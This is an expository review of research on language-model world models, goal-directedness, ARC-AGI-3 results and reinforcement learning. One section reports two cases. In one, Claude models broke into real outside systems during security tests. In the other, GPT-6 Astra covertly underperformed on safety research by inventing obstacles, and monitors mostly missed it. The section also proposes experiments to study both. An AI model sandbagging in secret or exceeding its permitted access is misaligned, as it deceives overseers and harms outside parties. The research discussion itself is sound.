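Sutton claims that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a language model has a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of its own actions. The second is whether a better world model makes an agent act better. Many developers assume that both answers are yes. There is reasonable evidence that language models can learn to predict results, but weaker evidence that this is why they succeed.

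### Predicting with and without an action

Suppose a log describes a kitchen every evening, and the cook turns on the oven one evening in five. A model that predicts only from earlier observations will give the oven a 20% chance of getting hot. A model that also knows what the cook does will put the chance near 100% if he turns the knob and near zero if he doesn't. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes these as passive and action-conditioned prediction. If o is an observation and a is an action, the two probabilities are:

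passive: p(next o | o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

action-conditioned: p(next o | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ, aₜ)

To compare its options, an agent needs to predict what would follow each action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires any useful world model to make such action-conditioned predictions. But including the action isn't always enough, as Ortega's two-box game showed.

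Text can teach a model both what people do and what happens next. In a record of someone working at a command line, commands alternate with the computer's output. Predicting the commands teaches the model what a person would do, and predicting the output teaches it how the computer responds. As Zhu points out, the same next-token loss can train both abilities. Sutton's description fits the commands but not the output, which comes from the computer rather than from a person deciding what to say next. Later training may not include predicting the output, however. The Rufus-Air recipe, for example, excludes tool results from the loss.

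### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early evidence that next-token prediction can create a world model. They trained a probe, which is a simple model, to recover the state of an Othello board from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

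Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model relies on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Their main case comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton found the law of gravitation, which explains those orbits and also answers other questions. A model that has learned Newton's law should easily work out the force on a planet.

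They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The data contained only the bodies' positions at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would not move.

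Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force between each planet and its sun. Since the data didn't include the masses, they supplied two true force values for each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. The correct formula, Newton's law, makes force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

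They also tested Othello, where the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned models to draw the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves. Next-token training had apparently taught the models to track as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. That knowledge still helped with the new task of deciding which colour had more pieces. A pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Earlier work by Vafa and others (2024) had similarly found models that predicted sequences well without representing the world coherently.

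These results show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct world model, but they leave open whether prediction can produce one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure on orbits to missing assumptions that physicists take for granted, such as that nearby positions are similar and that what happens next depends mostly on the recent past. Vafa's model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which ones were close together. A transformer with a few such general assumptions built in did learn the Newtonian model.

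Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain the problem differently. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of the current situation. Their remedy is to add a second prediction objective to next-token prediction, in which the model must predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a model fully meets both objectives, its internal state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. They also report better planning and reasoning than with ordinary training.

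### How well commercial models predict

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to three commercial models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work out what kind of problem it was before they could use the physics in their training data.

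Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested whether models can learn how a new world works by exploring it. They built 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. Players, both human and model, explored without a goal or reward and could restart as often as they liked. They then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or plan a route to a given arrangement. The 517 human participants did much better than the five leading models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs.

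More recent evidence comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team recorded agents at work in seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, web search and Android phones. It then gave models the history and the agent's next action and asked them to predict the response. Another model compared each prediction with the real response and rated it on five scales, which the team converted to a score out of 100:

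| Model | Command line | Software engineering | Web search | Average of seven environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 29.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 35.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 59.1 | 30.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397 billion parameters) | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 | 58.7 |

These are ratings, not percentages of correct answers. The judge required an exact match where the history determined the answer, such as the result of a calculation, but accepted any plausible value for details like the time. Web search scored lowest partly because the web changes, so nobody can deduce the results from the history.

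This result counts against a literal reading of Sutton's claim, because a computer's error message is something that happens, not something a person says. The test doesn't show how much the models learned from ordinary text, since all of them had further training. It also covers only software, where written records of actions and their results are unusually plentiful.

### Better predictions or just more training

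Several teams have trained an agent to predict its environment, found that its success rate rose, and attributed the improvement to better predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) by training the same agent on wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

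The training used about 20,000 recorded steps by another model. Each record gave the task, the history, the current observation and the action taken. The model wrote out some reasoning and then predicted what the environment would return. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded the prediction, never the completion of a task. The researchers ran three versions that differed only in the reward:

- **True targets.** The model got a reward if its prediction was close to what had really happened next.
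- **Mismatched targets.** The scoring was the same, but the target was a real observation from some other record.
- **Coin flips.** The model got a reward half the time at random, whatever it had written.

They then had each model attempt every household task 64 times, giving it a list of the possible actions at each step. They separately tested each model's predictions on 1,200 new records.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) | Actions that failed |
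|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

Mismatched targets made the model a much worse predictor than it had been before training, yet it kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. If true targets worked by improving the model's predictions, mismatched targets should have removed that gain. The coin flips are weaker evidence on this point, because the model trained on them also became a somewhat better predictor. But they show that a reward with no information about the environment can lead to most of the same improvement.

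Correct targets may still have helped a little. They added 2.75 points to single-attempt success, but the advantage disappeared when the model had eight attempts. The gain could also be partly chance, since an earlier team that trained the same model on correct targets reported 32.6%, give or take 2.1 points, over three runs.

In all three versions, the model wasted fewer steps after training. Before training, 63% of its steps produced no valid action, and it spent a quarter of them repeating a cycle. Training cut the repetition to between 2% and 3%. The models also reconsidered more often before acting. In one case, the model trained on mismatched targets wrongly predicted that it couldn't heat an apple in the microwave and considered the stove. It then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task.

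The model did benefit from being scored on its own predictions, even when the targets were wrong. When Che and colleagues shuffled the scores within each group of predictions, so that a prediction could receive another's score, single-attempt success fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. Shuffling the mismatched scores also raised prediction accuracy from 27.3% to 49.6%, so better prediction again accompanied a lower success rate.

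Without the list of possible actions, the untrained model almost never succeeded, and true targets helped least. Single-attempt success was 9.0% after training with true targets, 14.5% with mismatched targets and 14.3% with coin flips. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy, from 36.7% to 71.7%, but every version of the model succeeded on fewer than 2% of single attempts. A different training method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the target, gave similar results in ALFWorld with true targets (29.3%) and mismatched ones (26.7%).

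Che and colleagues also tried coin-flip rewards on a model that uses websites through screenshots. The share of 201 tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, but its single-attempt success rate rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%.

This is strong evidence that higher success after such training need not come from better predictions. It is weaker evidence about whether foresight helps a competent agent. A small model that fails at most of its actions can improve a lot just by acting sensibly, which may hide any benefit from looking ahead. Most mistakes in the household tasks can also be corrected, so trying the microwave takes little more effort than predicting what it will do. The prediction test measures what the model writes when asked for a prediction, so training on mismatched targets could have taught it to give wrong answers while leaving some of its knowledge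 of the environment intact.

### Evidence that prediction does help

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested prediction on harder tasks, with agents that work at a command line. They borrow Sutskever's argument that predicting something well means understanding what produced it. In ordinary RL, the agent reads the computer's replies, but the loss covers only its own commands. ECHO adds the replies:

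total loss = RL loss on commands + 0.05 × prediction loss on replies

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated a probability for every token. It also lets the agent learn from failed attempts, which still show what its commands do. The replies result from the agent's own actions, so they provide the kind of check on its knowledge that Sutton says pretraining lacks.

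The Microsoft team trained three starting models with and without the added loss. Each trained model made five attempts at each of the 89 difficult tasks in TerminalBench-2.0. The success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 2.70% (12 successes) with RL alone to 5.17% (23) with ECHO, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 5.17% (23) to 10.79% (48). The third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, hardly improved, from 7.64% (34) to 7.87% (35). These counts are small. The gains were more consistent on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training ones, at 5 to 10 percentage points for all three models.

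ECHO also made the models much better at predicting the replies to another model's commands, so they hadn't simply learned what follows the commands they usually give. RL alone barely changed this ability, although it raised Qwen3-8B's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. Like Che's results, this shows that an agent can become much more successful without predicting better. With ECHO, success reached 63.7%, about nine points higher than with RL alone. Part of that gain could come from the extra training signal rather than the content of the replies, because the main comparison is with RL alone and not with a version trained on mismatched replies.

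Shrivastava and colleagues then removed the task reward and continued training their best 8-billion-parameter agent only to predict replies. At its best point, success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 and 3.8 points on two other sets, but fell by 3.9 points on a fourth. They suspect that the Python tasks helped because their error messages indicate what to change next. When the weight on prediction was 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents ended up producing replies that were easy to predict but useless for the task.

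The Qwen team found similar gains in a larger model. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses, without using tools, and then tested it as an agent. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model was already fairly competent, so it probably wasn't just learning to issue valid commands. But this result, too, comes from comparing a model with and without this training, and Che's coin flips show how misleading that comparison can be.

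Another experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* comes closer to isolating the effect of prediction quality. An agent practised in an environment that a second model simulated by predicting each response. With Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator, which averaged 50.8 on the prediction test above, the agent's score on one benchmark went from 47.9 to 47.8. With the specialised Qwen-AgentWorld model, which averaged 58.7, the score rose to 55.0. The agent practised in both cases, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference, but the simulators may also differ in other ways, such as how varied or difficult their environments were.

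According to Che and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to predict the true state of a Rubik's cube made that state easier to read from the model's internal activity. The more accurately the researchers could read the state, the more the model gained from later reinforcement learning. Perhaps prediction helps more when success depends on tracking a complicated state, as with a cube, than when an agent can try actions and observe the results.

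### Having a forecast and using it

Even perfect predictions won't help an agent that doesn't use them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can process images try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting in the real one. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes into place. Except for the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some almost never used it, and others misread the results or relied on their own reasoning instead.

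An AIXI-style planner would always benefit from such a copy, because it has a rule for turning forecasts into choices. A language model has to learn when to look ahead and how to use the forecast. The GPT-5 exception suggests that stronger models may be better at this, but Qian and colleagues also found that larger GPT models used the simulator less often than smaller ones.

An agent may also learn to predict the wrong things. The next observation often includes details that don't affect the decision and leaves out facts that do. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had the agent identify what it needed to know before acting, then built training targets from relevant records of the results of earlier actions. This worked better than training it to predict the next observation. If that result holds more widely, Che's measure of accuracy may include much that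 an agent doesn't need to predict.

The theorems of Richens and colleagues imply that an agent which reliably reaches many multi-step goals has learned what its actions lead to. They don't imply that teaching a weak agent to predict will make it reliable, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

### What a decisive experiment would need

The most useful next step would be to repeat Che's controls on agents as capable as those in ECHO or *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Researchers could take an agent that already issues valid commands and train copies of it with different shares of true targets, from none to all. They could train each version several times. If foresight helps agents act, success should rise with the share of true targets, and the coin-flip version should do clearly worse.

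The tasks would have to reward foresight, so some actions should be impossible to undo, and the best option shouldn't be obvious from how people usually behave. In software, researchers can copy the environment and run the options the agent rejected as well as the one it chose. They could then check whether it had predicted the results of each. They couldn't check this from a record of its choices alone.

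Researchers could also give the agent a true or false forecast just before it acts. If false forecasts changed its choices and true ones improved them, the agent would clearly be using predictions to decide. If it performed equally well with either, better world models would be unlikely to help until developers taught it to use them.

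## How well current models pursue the goals they are given

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks an ability the task needs, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. The final score looks the same in both cases. The critics would expect the second kind of failure, since they think prediction gives a system no reason to use what it knows to pursue a goal.

### Separating ability from its use

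Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure this. They define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system uses the abilities it has to reach the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of ability − random return)

The return is the average score on the task, and the random return is what a system would get by choosing actions at random. A result of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the system's abilities.

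In an example with invented numbers, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Model A measures well and could average 17 cm with full effort, but its towers average 16.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Model B measures badly and could average only 16 cm with full effort. Its towers do average 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1. This means it is fully goal-directed, even though its towers are shorter than Model A's.

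Nobody can directly observe the return a model would get if it fully used its abilities, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the parts of each task separately. In their simplest task, a model had to build the tallest two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would help.

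The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, by asking for the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added one of these errors to the true height of each block in the tower task and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The true combined height of the chosen pair, averaged over 10,000 simulated rounds, is the height the model would have reached if it had measured as accurately during the tower task as it did when measuring was the whole task.

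In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which required only reasoning. A third task added building the towers, but each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and one update in five included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined the others, so the model had to measure, plan and build. For these tasks, the separate tests covered thinking of arrangements, comparing them, choosing the best and building a specified one.

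### What the block towers showed

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured the height of five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then moved on without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block in the experiment.

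Low ability doesn't explain this. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when told exactly what to build, but did no better than other models when they also had to decide on the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but had very high goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did in the separate test. Overall, these two came closest to using their full abilities. They seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring, but the gap was small enough to be chance. The researchers also ruled out the amount of text the models had to keep track of as the cause.

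Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the towers fell far short of what the model could have built. Neither message contains any information about blocks. Their effect resembles that of the "Professor Smith" prompt, and is what one would expect from a system that predicts how a keen or a bored person would continue.

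The results are also some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also had the models build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and watched whether they tried again. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was similar on this test.

The method has weaknesses. If a model is careless even in the separate tests, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The experiments used only toy blocks, and all eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried newer reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

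### Games without instructions

The biggest change since then has been on *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of turn-based puzzle games. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. They test information gathering harder than the blocks do, because the agent isn't told what is worth finding out. They also remove some of the help that Roitblat calls human work, since the agent has to figure out what the problem is. The designers still chose the goal and built it into the game.

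In the spring of 2026, the leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and found that the models often identified what a control did but failed to build a plan on it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified a control that rotated a container by the fourth step and one that dipped it in paint by the sixth, but it never combined them to copy the target pattern. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what clicking did, then applied the same misinterpretation to the second level and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to find the right idea, but it then dropped the idea and considered whether the game was Tetris or Pong.

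By the autumn, several models could solve nearly all the games. The table combines figures from three ARC Prize sources (its spring analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the running list in *Results*) and from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the foundation's December announcement. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

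| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Under the provider's setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could solve the games.

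Astra showed purposive competence in a separate trial where it could run its own code. It wrote a set of small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare Astra's predictions with what it then saw.

An agent can do this without changing its weights during play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard for the same benchmark. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. Its weights were not trained on the test games.

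ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, so an agent that understands a game can be sure that its plan will work.

### Whether the model is the agent

In the table, the same model can score 30 or 48 points higher when the software around it preserves its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model solved all six levels of a game when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed, though no leading model had previously got past the first level. The May scores may therefore understate what those models could do. But the rise from 0.43% to 62.7% happened under the standard setup, so most of the progress must have come from the models.

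The gap between the setups bears on an argument by Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, that agents built on language models are not normal agents. An agent, they say, must be something one can tell apart from its surroundings. It has to remain the same agent during a task and from one run to the next, and its actions have to be consistent with its aims. They think four features of language models undermine this:

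- A model is stateless. It keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless someone puts it back into the input.
- Its output is partly random, so the same request can lead to contradictory answers.
- Small changes of wording can produce large changes in behaviour.
- Everything reaches it as tokens, which may lose information about the things they describe.

Perrier and Bennett say that memory and tools don't solve these problems. They want developers to measure how stable an agent is before, during and after deployment, but they don't oppose using such agents.

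The game results support them about statelessness. When Astra has to rely on its own notes, it loses track of things it had worked out, so the thing that pursues the goal is the model together with its memory. But the results count against the claim that the problem remains when memory is added, because added memory nearly removed it on these games. The stable order of Everitt's models is also hard to reconcile with the idea that their traits disappear under small changes. Randomness and sensitivity to wording are matters of degree, and people show both. Unless they are large enough to make an agent lose track of its goal, which researchers can measure, they don't weaken the case that it has one.

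### Real work

Most jobs, unlike games, have no clear signal that the goal has been met. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

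Hong found that on research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. Settling for a first attempt looks much like measuring each block only once, as models did in the study by Everitt and colleagues, who also had to nudge them to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best. But the models in Hong's study preferred their own output to better work by people, so they may have stopped early because they couldn't see what was wrong. That would be a lack of ability rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Hong didn't test the parts of each task separately, so the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

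The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, using stronger software around the models. GPT-5.5 scored less than 0.5% on games that ordinary people can solve. Perhaps it did better at the freelance work because people have written so much about how to do it.

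METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best models in Everitt's study, and found that the time horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. As of late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

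Completing a long task is good evidence that an agent can correct course, because an agent that never repairs its mistakes seldom finishes one. But the qualifier "well-specified" is important, because current models pursue a goal best when they can check whether they have reached it, as with a failing test or an unsolved level. They do worse when somebody has to judge the quality of the work. Amodei's main remaining doubt was also about such tasks.

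### Too much effort and too little

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models departed from what people wanted by breaking into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

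Everitt's formula would not flag this behaviour, because it compares a model's return with the return it could have had. If the return counted only success at the test, a model would get the full score for reaching the target by any means. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require an agent to be only partly goal-directed, because the end doesn't justify every means. The testers wanted an exercise that stayed inside the simulation, but the goal they wrote down covered only part of what they wanted.

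OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without saying that it was holding back. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research, but only about 10% when they were described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

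This comparison measures the same ability in two settings, so one can roughly express it in Everitt's terms. If random actions would complete nothing and Astra could complete at most 16%, its goal-directedness on the safety version was about 10/16, or 0.6. If Astra could complete more than 16%, the figure is lower. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found the exact cause.

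### Whose goals they are

The models in Anthropic's tests had a goal at least in the modest sense that Rosenblueth's torpedo has one. Astra's behaviour is harder to explain, because it doesn't follow from the user's goal. A second aim, to avoid contributing to work it had doubts about, would explain both the lower score and the invented obstacles. By the standard in Sutton's 2016 essay, the usefulness of that explanation is a reason to say that the model had the aim. Other explanations don't require a second aim, though. The model may have learned from many descriptions of reluctant employees and continued the text as one would. Or the word "safety" may have reduced its effort, much as a discouraging prompt reduced Gemini's.

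Critics can answer both cases by saying that the goals are borrowed from people. Goddu and colleagues could say that the intruding models were carrying out their testers' goal, the way a map serves a traveller. Astra went against what its user had asked, so critics would have to trace its goal to someone else. It could have come from the people whose writing the model learned to imitate, as Sutton's argument suggests, or from the developers' rewards, as *Transforming Agency* would have it. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which fits the second suggestion but doesn't establish it.

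An agent can effectively pursue a goal that someone else gave it, as a servant does for an employer. Where the goal came from matters less for predicting what the agent will do than whether it keeps pursuing the goal when the wording changes, when it loses its memory or when it meets an obstacle. Birhane and McGann would still deny that the agent has a goal of its own, because it has nothing to lose.

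### Experiments that could tell

Everitt and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks across tens of fields. Jobs like Epoch's would be a good place to start. Researchers could ask an agent only to find the flaws in a draft, then see whether it leaves similar flaws in its own work. An agent that finds them in the draft but leaves them in its own report has an ability it isn't using. If it misses them in both, it needs better judgement rather than more encouragement. Running each test with and without preserved reasoning would show how much of any shortfall is due to lost memory.

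To test why Astra underperforms, researchers could vary the content of the work and its label separately, describing an ethically doubtful task in neutral terms and presenting a harmless one as safety research. If effort fell whenever a task was labeled safety research, whatever its content, the model would be reacting to the label. If effort fell only when the task itself was doubtful, across many different descriptions, a stable aim would be the better explanation. The researchers could then block the model's usual way of holding back, for example by having a program check every obstacle it reports. A model with a stable aim should find another way to hold back, and should do so much more often than one that is only repeating familiar excuses.

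Researchers could study the reckless intrusions with a different test. They would put an agent in a sealed copy of a network, gradually add signs that the network is real, and give the agent an approved way to stop and report those signs. They would record how much evidence it takes before the agent stops, and whether a bigger reward for finishing delays it. Unlike a task-completion score, this would measure how the agent weighs its assigned goal against everything else people want from it.

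## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on text

The commercial models that now pursue goals well have had both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), so their success doesn't show which one taught them to do it. Pretraining might have taught them how people reach goals, with RL only bringing out what they had learned, or RL might have taught them something that no text contained. The best evidence comes from smaller open models, which researchers can test before and after RL.

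### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, is a common form of RL for language models. It needs a set of problems and a way to score answers, such as a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
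3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the model.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

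Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes a pointless detour in a right answer more likely. Sutton's chess player, by contrast, can tell which moves helped by keeping a running estimate of the chance of winning. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel concedes that a reward at the end of an attempt carries about one bit of information, even if the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long.

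### Why the starting model matters

GRPO learns only from the model's own answers, so it works only if some of them are right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem. The table shows the results expected from a run of that size if the success rate stayed at its starting value.

| Starting success rate | Groups of 16 with at least one right answer | Right answers per step | Right answers in the whole run |
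|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 in 5 | 819 | 163,840 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 | 8 | 1,638 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 62.5 million | 0.000008 | 0.0016 |

If the model has a one in a thousand chance of answering correctly, the first training step yields about eight right answers. Training makes answers like them more likely, so later steps yield more. If the chance is one in a billion, the run would almost certainly produce no right answers, and a run 600 times as long would produce only one on average.

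A network with random weights, choosing from 100,000 tokens at random, would have a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing one particular ten-token command. Pretraining raises the success rate enough that reinforcement learning (RL) has some successes to reinforce. Developers can also raise it for particular problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little help from a teacher on problems just out of the model's reach produced some right answers, which RL could then reinforce.

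### Whether imitation is a proper starting point

Sutton rejects the idea that text gives RL a good start. He told Patel that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so a system with no way to tell what is true can't have one. He also said that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that in practice, over the history of AI, this "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

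Patel replies that a text-trained model's knowledge matters if it helps the model learn from ground truth, whether one calls that knowledge a prior or just a model of people. Models have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and written working applications, and he thinks RL could not have produced either from scratch. He also points out that AlphaGo, which started from human games, was superhuman, although AlphaZero, which started without them, was better.

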